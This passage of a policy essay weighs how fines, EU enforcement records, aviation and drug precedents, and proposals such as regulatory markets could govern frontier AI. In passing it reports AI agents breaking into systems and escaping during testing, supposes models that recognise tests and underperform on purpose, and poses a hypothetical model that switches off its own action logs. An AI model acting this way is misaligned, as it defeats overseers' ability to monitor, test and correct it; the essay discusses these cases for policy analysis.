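The first row of the table is based on a company whose run rate rose from \$6 billion to \$20 billion, which would have earned about \$11.6 billion in revenue. The largest possible fine would be \$349 million, even though journalists might describe it as a \$20 billion company.

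The probability is harder to estimate, because several things have to go right for the regulator. It has to learn of the offence, the law has to cover it, the regulator has to decide on a heavy fine, and the decision has to survive in court. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the chances are 60%, 50%, 50% and 80%, each given the ones before. Then

$$p = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 12\%$$

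That is half the value of $p$ that the \$70 billion company's fine would need. If a court settled the scope question in the Commission's favour, the second figure would rise to 100% and $p$ to 24%, which is just enough. If the regulator learned of every offence but the scope remained in doubt, $p$ would reach only 20%. On these numbers, a clear statute would raise $p$ more than perfect detection would. Different guesses could easily reverse that ranking, but a chain of fairly likely steps could still produce an unlikely fine.

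American state fines are much smaller. California's limit is \$1 million per violation, so a prosecutor would have to prove 500 separate violations at the maximum fine to cancel the hypothetical gain. Much would depend on how a court counted violations. If a company broke its published safety plan once and 700 agents escaped as a result, the court would most naturally count one violation rather than 700. A \$1 million fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, though it may still matter to a company that wants to avoid a court ruling against it.

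This model of a company is crude, and the calculation estimates only what fines would achieve by themselves. Managers may also care about their customers' opinion or about not causing a disaster, and lawsuits could make carelessness more expensive.

### The record against large platforms

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law for online platforms, suggests how it might enforce the AI Act, since it enforces both, often against American companies. Since 2023 it has opened more than a dozen DSA proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach. By late 2026 it had fined three companies: AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million.

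The first fine, on X, came in December 2025, almost two years after the Commission opened the case. If METR's long-run trend held, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow almost 13-fold in that time. A developer could withdraw the model at issue and release several successors before the Commission reached a decision. A decision about how the company tests its models would therefore stay relevant longer than one about a particular model.

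The 20 preliminary findings have led to three fines, but some cases are still open, and others ended because the company changed its service. The Commission recently closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised changes that included making it easier to report illegal content. Officials say that their decisions have to stand up in court and that they aim to improve services, not to impose penalties for their own sake. If the promised changes happen, this is a fair defence, and the number of fines understates what enforcement achieved.

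The case closest to AI is less encouraging. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexual images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026. It was still open on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called the case a test of whether the law works. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks every year. X had filed three of these reports. None assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

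Vergnolle argues that platforms should have to include in their risk assessments any service they have built into their own product. The AI Act has a similar weakness, since developers of frontier models assess their own risks first. If a company can exclude an internal test from the assessment, the regulator may receive a document that looks complete but omits the problem. The Grok case is easier than most misalignment cases would be, because nobody disputes that the images are illegal.

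Enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law, suggests that a regulator can impose large fines and still be a weak enforcer. Irish officials, who lead many of the cases against American technology companies, fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring data to the United States. They had not wanted to fine Meta at all, and did so only after the board of European privacy regulators overruled them. In an earlier case against WhatsApp, they proposed a fine of no more than €50 million, which rose to €225 million after the board intervened.

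Enforcement was also slow. On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the privacy group noyb complained about Facebook's legal basis for using personal data. The Irish regulator announced its decision in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. Companies have appealed many of the largest fines, and under Irish law the regulator can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it.

The AI Act gives the AI Office direct responsibility for general-purpose models, so a developer gains nothing by putting its European office in a lenient country. The drafters had evidently learned from the GDPR. However, no board of fellow regulators can overrule the AI Office if it is too timid, and it answers to a Commission that also negotiates trade with the United States.

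### Staff and access

The AI Office is small for the job. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that it had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026. Just over 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In July the Commission announced 38 more people, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and some of their questions went into the November requests, but most of them have other jobs.

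Forty capable people could investigate one company quite well. They might struggle to investigate several at once while also reviewing more than 30 other companies' answers about training data, though other units would presumably do some of that work. Hiring more people is difficult because EU salaries follow fixed grades, while a frontier developer can offer an experienced safety researcher several times as much, partly in shares. A regulator can attract people who believe in the work or want the experience, but it may lose them just as they become useful. This is the revolving door described in the section on capture, and it can weaken a regulator even without favouritism.

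Until August the Commission also lacked reliable access to the models. By May, when OpenAI offered to let it examine GPT-5.5 Cyber, officials had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The institute had no legal power to demand this. Its technical reputation, or Anthropic's confidence that it would keep the model secure, seems to have mattered more than the EU's statute.

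Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, and since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand it. Investigating a break-in takes more than access to a model, though. Investigators would also need the logs of what the agents did, the design of the test, and the messages in which staff discussed any warning signs. The Commission could get much of this by requesting documents and interviewing employees. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which might turn up things that nobody thought to request.

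In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups point out that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. They urge the Commission to use every step the Act provides: evaluating the models, then removing them from the market, then fining the companies.

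### Orders, bans and publicity

People who think enforcement works often say that fines are the wrong way to measure it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence under its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Instead it seeks an order, and penalties follow if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid \$5 billion in 2019 for violating it, about 9% of the previous year's revenue. Its shares rose on news of the fine, apparently because investors had feared worse, perhaps an order to change how the company made money.

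American courts have been reluctant to make large technology firms sell parts of their business. In September 2026 a federal judge rejected the government's request that Google sell its ad exchange to remedy its illegal monopoly in advertising technology. She instead ordered Google to let publishers export their data and to stop favouring its own tools, and she appointed a monitor and a technical committee for six years, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). An independent monitor inside a frontier AI developer for six years, with access to its containment systems, would probably do more about misaligned agents than a fine of any plausible size, even though critics can call the Google remedy mild.

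A ban from the EU market could cost a developer far more than a fine. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its \$70 billion turnover in the EU, or \$14 billion a year. A ban would cost it as much as the maximum fine after 55 days, and almost seven times as much after a year. The power to restrict a model therefore matters more in negotiations than its lack of recorded use so far would suggest.

The same feature makes the threat less believable. European hospitals, banks and software companies would all lose the product on the same day and would quickly complain to the Commission. AP notes that EU fines on American technology companies have already irritated Trump, and Vergnolle describes intense American pressure to scale back the DSA. If a company sees only a 2% chance of being cut off for a year, its expected loss in the calculation above is \$280 million, less than the hypothetical gain. A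 narrower order, such as suspending one feature until the company fixes it, would cost the company less but might be much more likely.

Bans work best on products that are plainly harmful and easy to see. On 2 December, when the EU's ban on AI tools for non-consensual sexual images took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*). Officials know which app stores to check for a forbidden app, but an unreleased model isn't in any store. The Commission could only threaten action against the developer's other products, and it would have to show that those broke the law too.

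Publicity is quicker, and regulators can produce it without winning a case. A subpoena makes the news on the day a company receives it. In the poll that CBS News cites, eight in ten American adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, Grande (2026) reports that the heads of both companies have since pointed to their own voluntary pauses while calling for stricter rules. No regulator had ordered those pauses, so the threat of a fine can't be the only thing that influences the companies. Outsiders can't tell how much the investigations contributed.

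Enforcement that relies on publicity falls hardest on companies that look for problems and report what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their break-ins and then received the subpoenas, while Virkkunen said that she knew of incidents at other companies. A developer that kept poor logs would have less to disclose and might avoid the attention. Members of the Scientific Panel have warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. If regulators punish disclosure more reliably than carelessness, they will probably hear about fewer incidents.

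## Where regulation has controlled dangerous technologies

The regulators of aircraft and medicines also started late, shared authority with other governments and faced companies that wanted easier rules. Flying still became far safer, and the United States stopped companies from selling new medicines without evidence that they worked. A critic therefore has to explain why these weaknesses would prevent success with AI when they didn't with aircraft and medicines. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes this objection and says that regulation contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. Whether the objection holds depends on why regulation worked in those industries and whether frontier AI resembles them in those respects.

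### Civil aviation

Orville Wright made the first powered flight in 1903, but Congress passed no general law on aviation safety until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Industry leaders asked for the law because they believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Brief History*, the act allowed the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce air traffic rules.

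Later aviation reforms followed fatal crashes. Crashes killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931 and Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, and in 1938 Congress created an independent aviation authority with its own accident investigators. By 1956 air traffic had more than doubled since World War II, and the government had done little about the risk of midair collisions. On 30 June that year, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Almost 26 months later, after two more midair collisions, Congress created the agency that became the FAA.

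The Grand Canyon disaster was only one reason for the 1958 law. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* notes that four months before the collision, Eisenhower had appointed an adviser to plan for growing air traffic. In 1967, accident investigation moved to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which could examine the FAA's mistakes as well as an airline's.

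Arnold Barnett of MIT has measured worldwide safety since then by counting how many passengers board a commercial flight for each one who dies. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his figures:

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

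This is a 39-fold improvement. The 1,000-fold figure is presumably measured from aviation's early years. Total deaths also fell, although far more people now fly. *Flying safer than ever*, by the aviation data company Cirium, puts average passenger deaths at about 137 a year over the five years to 2024, compared with 680 a year in the 2000s.

Regulation's contribution to this trend is uncertain. MIT News reports that Barnett does not claim to explain the trend, but suggests a mixture of better technology, training, and the work of the FAA and NTSB. His figures begin ten years after the 1958 law, so they can't show what changed when it passed.

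Differences between countries suggest that better aircraft are only part of the reason flying has become safer. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, yet in 2018–2022 the death rate in the countries with the worst records was 36.5 times the rate in the safest group. But many of those countries also have less money for airports and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation.

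### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937, the United States began requiring approval before a drug could go on sale. A 1938 law required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could then start selling the drug unless the FDA objected within a set period.

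In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also prescribed for morning sickness. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the application, didn't trust the company's safety data and kept asking for more. Global Health NOW reports that the company withdrew its application after it became clear that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

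About 20,000 Americans still took thalidomide in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial, and the FDA identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug. The law controlled sales much more tightly than testing. The AI break-ins of 2026 exposed a similar gap, since they happened while companies were testing or training their agents.

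Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices, weak evidence and exaggerated advertising. Thalidomide gave his bill the support it needed, and Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled studies", as FDA's *Promoting Safe and Effective Drugs for 100 Years* explains. The law also required them to report side effects and tightened control over experimental drugs. The final law left out Kefauver's price controls, according to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

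The result looks like a compromise. A safety disaster led to a law largely about effectiveness, and the industry remained free to set prices. The law still changed medicine. Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States, Part II* (2024) describes how government contractors tested the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. The FDA has since had companies withdraw or relabel thousands of prescription products. That count is evidence that the agency used its powers, but it doesn't measure how many lives they saved. Economists have long complained that the extra testing delays useful drugs.

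Kelsey's case shows the advantage of granting a reserve power early. The power she used was already 22 years old when the thalidomide application arrived. If Congress had waited until thalidomide caused harm to create that power, the drug would probably have gone on sale in the United States, as it did elsewhere.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulation later failed badly. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new software feature called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights.

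The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how little the FAA knew about MCAS. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016, within hours of making MCAS more powerful, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

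American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and the agency had done so for more than 50 years. At first it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the respondents who did this work said they felt undue pressure. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on some safety questions.

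The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, call this regulatory capture. The overruling of experts is better evidence of capture than the delegation, which could simply reflect a shortage of staff. The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA had nevertheless misunderstood MCAS, and Boeing's delegated employees were not independent enough. A company and its regulator can therefore both follow the required procedures and still approve a dangerous product.

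Fines had done little to prevent this. In 2015 Boeing paid \$12 million to settle earlier safety cases, about 0.015% of its gross profit over the five years in which most of the violations occurred. Grounding the aircraft was much more effective. Because authority was divided, China, the EU and Canada could stop MAX flights before the FAA did, which protected passengers while the lead regulator hesitated. However, the Senate Commerce Committee's staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests during the MAX's recertification.

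Barnett's figure for 2018–2022 includes both 737 MAX crashes and is still the best in his table. The crashes show that a good regulator can decline, but one very bad failure did not undo decades of improvement.

### Bank supervision before 2008

American banks were closely supervised before the financial crisis, and examiners worked permanently inside the largest ones. Koonin finds roughly this arrangement promising for AI. Washington Mutual, which had about \$300 billion in assets, still collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, depended on fees from the institutions it oversaw, and Washington Mutual was the largest of them. Countrywide, a big mortgage lender, had switched to the same supervisor in 2007, which was an example of regulatory arbitrage within one country.

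From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the five largest independent investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, if they accepted its supervision. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies. The banks had joined the programme voluntarily, so their case is weaker evidence about binding rules than Washington Mutual's.

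Many of the financial industry's models used data from decades when American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide. Years of good results therefore gave little warning, and when prices fell, many institutions got into trouble at the same time. In 2011, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it.

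### Conditions for success

These cases suggest five conditions under which safety regulation works well. Frontier AI meets none of them fully.

| Condition | Aircraft and medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are visible, frequent and survivable for society | Holds for crashes, partly for side effects | Partly holds |
| A regulator approves the product before sale | Holds | Fails |
| Investigators are independent of the regulator | Holds for aircraft | Fails |
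| Companies lose customers when safety fails | Partly holds | Partly holds |
| The product stays the same long enough to test | Mostly holds | Fails |

Aviation regulators had many accidents to learn from, and nobody could overlook them. Cirium counts 20 to 30 fatal airline accidents a year in earlier decades. Bank failures on the scale of 2008 are rare, and the risks build up out of sight. AI has both kinds of failure. Deleted inboxes and break-ins happen often enough for regulators to learn from them, though OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack. Society could also survive any plane crash, but it might not survive the worst AI failure.

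Developers don't need approval from any American regulator or the European Commission to release a frontier model. An approval rule would have to cover testing as well as release, as drug law has since thalidomide.

AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it has no legal power to make a company cooperate. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve incident reporting under the EU AI Act by creating independent investigators and separating reports from liability, as aviation does. Companies would then have less reason to fear reporting a break-in.

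Customers can push companies toward safety or away from it. Fear of flying gave early aviation companies a reason to want safety rules. But Boeing's customers, the airlines, save money when pilots don't need simulator training for a new aircraft, and Boeing designed the MAX to avoid that requirement. Bank customers with insured deposits had little reason to check whether their bank was sound. Similarly, AI customers have little reason to leave a company because its product harms strangers.

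The last condition is probably the hardest for AI to meet. A pill's chemistry doesn't change after approval, and Boeing produced only 13 versions of the 737 in half a century. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change so quickly that an audit before release has to assess something that is still changing, and that people disagree more about what to measure than they do about airworthiness. The 737 MAX case suggests that changes during review matter, since Boeing altered MCAS late in development and important FAA officials didn't know.

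Aviation also has an agreed safety standard, which is no more than about one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. By the earlier approximation, $p \approx 3/n$, showing that a system meets it through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead rely on the known failure rates of parts and on backup systems, which MCAS lacked when it relied on one sensor. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that many uses of AI have no accident record from which to set such a standard, and that no major jurisdiction has chosen one.

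The list of conditions deserves some suspicion because many other lists would fit the cases equally well. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and there are only four cases here, all chosen with the outcomes known. *Beyond Training* cites Vermeer's conclusion that nuclear power, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each offer partial lessons for AI but no complete template. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who compare AI with other safety-regulated industries are still fairly optimistic about adapting proven methods.

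A legislature can create two of the missing conditions, approval before sale and independent investigation, which aviation and medicine also lacked at first.

### What the history does to the argument

The premise about delay is much weaker for harms that are limited and repeated. Aviation went 23 years without a federal safety law and still became extremely safe. This history is not reassuring about a harm that society could not survive, because each industry learned from disasters.

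Industry influence is also less damaging than the argument implies. Aviation companies asked for the 1926 law, and the 1962 drug law was valuable even without price controls. But influence can do serious damage when a regulator depends on the companies it regulates for facts or funding, as the MAX and the banks show.

Regulation has a mixed record when authority is divided among countries. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide protected most Americans even though 21 other countries had approved it, because a pill has to enter a country to hurt people there. But keeping an AI model off the American market would not stop AI agents abroad from attacking American computers.

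The enforcement premise holds for fines but looks weaker for orders that keep a product out of use. Regulators could ground every Boeing 737 MAX because they controlled whether it flew, but they have much less control over an AI model running inside its developer's own systems.

These precedents weaken the premise about specifying alignment the least. Drug regulators approve medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, but a medicine can't recognise a clinical trial and behave differently in it, as an AI system might.

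Aviation's record also doesn't establish that regulation alone is enough. Airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, and engineers kept improving the aircraft. The MAX shows what can happen when a company does only what the rules require. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

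## Regulatory designs meant to reduce lag and capture

Before the 737 MAX crashes, hardly anyone outside Boeing knew enough to ask for a rule requiring the company to report that simulator test, though such a rule would have been easy to write afterward. Several proposals for AI address this problem by changing who writes the detailed rules, how quickly the rules can be revised, and who pays for the checking. They treat lag and capture as flaws in regulatory design, but most reduce one flaw at the risk of worsening another.

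### Soft law

Soft law means measures, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards, that create real expectations but can't be directly enforced in court. Marchant, who described the pacing problem, argues for soft law in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Fifteen years earlier he had heard people insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and in 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to it. Guidelines are quicker to write than laws and easier to abandon if they fail, and they can apply in many countries at once.

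Soft law's weakness is enforcement. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. The more effective ones had legitimacy and some indirect means of enforcement. Leading journals, for example, publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and courts can hold it liable for the resulting damage.

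These pressures would work unevenly on misalignment. A journal can't pressure a developer that doesn't need to publish in it. Marchant also concedes that guidelines work best when companies gain by following them, and that AI often calls for guidelines that reduce profits. Keeping its best model switched off during an investigation could cost a developer a fortune, whereas adopting a common format for incident reports would cost very little.

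Governments start more of these programmes than any other kind of organisation does. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidelines for tracking and monitoring AI agents. Such guidelines become part of regulation only when a binding law relies on them, as the EU AI Act relies on its code of practice. Officials can then revise the details without amending the law, but companies get another chance to bargain over them.

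### Broad statutes, triggers and expiry dates

A legislature can also enact a general duty and let a regulator write the details. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk, or designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Parliament or the member governments can veto a change to the threshold within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. This process is much faster than passing the Act, which took the EU three years.

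American agencies have less freedom. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A law that only directed an agency to keep frontier AI safe would therefore invite lawsuits. Listing the agency's powers in detail would make the law easier to defend in court, but the law would go out of date sooner.

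The law also needs a trigger that determines whom the duty covers. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Because it sets no compute threshold, this trigger would still work if training methods changed, and it could catch a small but dangerous model. But a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it, and a model that recognises a test might do worse on purpose. Legislators could keep compute as the first filter and use test results to decide which further duties apply.

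Ball would apply the law to companies rather than to individual models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and that many thresholds did not account for "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. A law that covers a company covers everything it builds, including models it uses only internally. That would close the gap that the break-ins exposed, although a new company's first model might not be covered.

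Expiry dates address the worry that bad laws stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models, in a programme that would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Seven years is still a long time in AI. At METR's full-series rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 13 times in that period, growing about 8,000-fold.

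A short expiry date makes a law easier for its opponents to end. They need the House, the Senate and the president to repeal a permanent law, but an expiring law ends unless its supporters win over all three. If companies again have a 30% chance of blocking a bill at each stage, renewal succeeds only 34% of the time. Congress could avoid much of this risk by making the regulator's powers permanent and letting only its technical rules expire. If a rule lapsed, the general duty would still apply.

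### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a more radical change, which they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. They think governments lack the technical ability to write good AI rules, but that leaving the job to industry lets unelected people decide which risks society should accept. Their scheme divides the work:

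1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a "reasonably low" rate of accidents.
2. Private companies apply for a licence to regulate, and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every developer to hire a licensed regulator and pay its fees.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the developer and penalises violations.
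5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome. One that loses its licence loses its business.

The government has authority over the private regulator, which has authority over the developer that pays it. A statutory audit, like the one Illinois requires, gives the private firm less power because the firm checks the developer but does not govern it.

The scheme reduces lag because a private regulator can change its requirements without waiting for a legislature. Competition gives the regulator a reason to invest in better testing methods, and it could pay researchers more than the EU's AI Office can. The scheme might also reduce the problems caused by divided authority, since one private regulator could hold licences in several countries.

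The difficulty for misalignment lies in the outcome. Officials can count fraudulent transactions, but the worst failures of misaligned AI should be so rare that there is nothing to count. Take two private regulators with five clients each. The strict one keeps each client's chance of a disaster to 0.1% a year, and the lax one allows 1%. After five years, the chance that neither regulator has seen a disaster is

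$$0.999^{25} \times 0.99^{25} \approx 76\%$$

Both regulators would then have spotless records, and the government could not tell from those records which licence to withdraw. It could judge the regulators by smaller failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions, but only if those failures predict the large ones. Otherwise it has to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise the scheme was meant to supply.

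### Shopping for a lenient regulator

Critics of private regulators worry that clients will choose the most lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks that wanted to sell mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view. The agencies had official recognition, and many financial rules relied on their ratings, so a government licence did not prevent the problem by itself. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

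Hadfield and Clark's answer is that the government audits the private regulators. Let $g$ be the profit a regulator makes by being lenient, $V$ the value of its licence, and $q$ the chance that the government catches it and takes the licence away. A regulator that cares only about money will be strict when

$$qV > g$$

If leniency is worth \$30 million to a regulator and the licence \$100 million, the government has to catch more than 30% of lenient regulators to make leniency unprofitable. That would be hard if their records all look clean. The frontier market also has few customers, so losing one could cost a regulator a large share of its income, and a developer could use that in negotiations.

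A more direct remedy is to stop clients from choosing their auditors. In a randomised trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The method should transfer to AI audits where a second tester can repeat the first tester's measurement, but judgements about whether a model is aligned are harder to recheck than smoke readings.

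Legislators have found this remedy hard to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, but the final law required only a study, and regulators never adopted the plan. The FRONTIER Act takes a milder approach to the private verifiers it would license. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), congressional auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry. A report could embarrass a verifier that went easy on AI companies, but it wouldn't remove the verifier's reason for doing so.

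Another possibility is a single private regulator that every company must join. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies couldn't choose between regulators, but they would have only one to influence, and it would have no competitors to push it to improve its methods.

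### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Under Ball's voluntary scheme, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The government could authorise several bodies with different methods, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

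A developer would presumably join if it expected the lawsuits it avoided to cost more than certification. If certification cost \$20 million, a developer that expected to pay \$50 million a year over misuse would join, but one that expected to pay \$5 million would not. The offer therefore depends on courts being willing to hold developers responsible for what their customers do. Careless developers that underestimate their legal risk might be the least likely to join.

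The scheme's protection covers misuse, so a certified developer could still be sued if its agent attacked someone without being told to. This preserves a useful incentive, but a developer worried mainly about misalignment gains little by joining. The standard of care could still help, because the precautions Ball wants to encourage include research on alignment and control.

Some campaigners reject an opt-in approach. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Their demands would allow private auditors but would not let developers decline an audit.

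California has come closest to trying Ball's approach. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Governor Newsom signed both bills in September 2026. The early texts show how legislators approached the design, but the final statutes may require something different, and neither law has been in place long enough to show whether certification makes models safer.

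### A permanent expert body

A public body with its own testers, and the power to inspect developers and halt their models, would depend less on what companies chose to tell it. It could also respond to a new danger without waiting for a new law. Aviation and drug regulators have used this design the longest. It can weaken when the regulator delegates too much of its work to the company it oversees, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

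Senator Warner's July bill would create an AI Risk Board and require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before it goes on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to do so would pay at least \$100,000 a day. Over a year, that minimum comes to \$36.5 million, or about 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in \$70 billion. Because the deadline depends on a release, the agency might never get access to a model that stayed inside the company.

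Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a cabinet department for AI. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that developers would need a federal charter and approval before every advanced release, and would have to give regulators full access. Development of the most powerful systems would stop until the department had staff and rules in place. Regulatory lag would then hold up companies instead of exposing the public, as it usually does. The pause would also give companies a strong reason to press for quick, weak rules, and a government that disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the department understaffed.

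Warner also joined Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim in sponsoring the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, part of a push for stronger federal oversight described in PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). After the election, Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

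Strong designs have fared badly in the states too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Even a design that would resist capture once enacted must first pass a legislature that companies influence.

### One dangerous behaviour under two designs

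In this hypothetical case, an engineer notices in month 1 that a new model, which the company uses only internally, switches off its action logs when a task goes badly. No test checks for this and no rule mentions it. The timings below are invented but reasonably favorable to both designs.

| | Regulatory market | Permanent public body |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The private regulator, in month 1, under its contract with the developer | The agency, in month 1, under a legal duty to report |
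| Who may act | The private regulator can restrict the model within days | The agency can halt the model within days |
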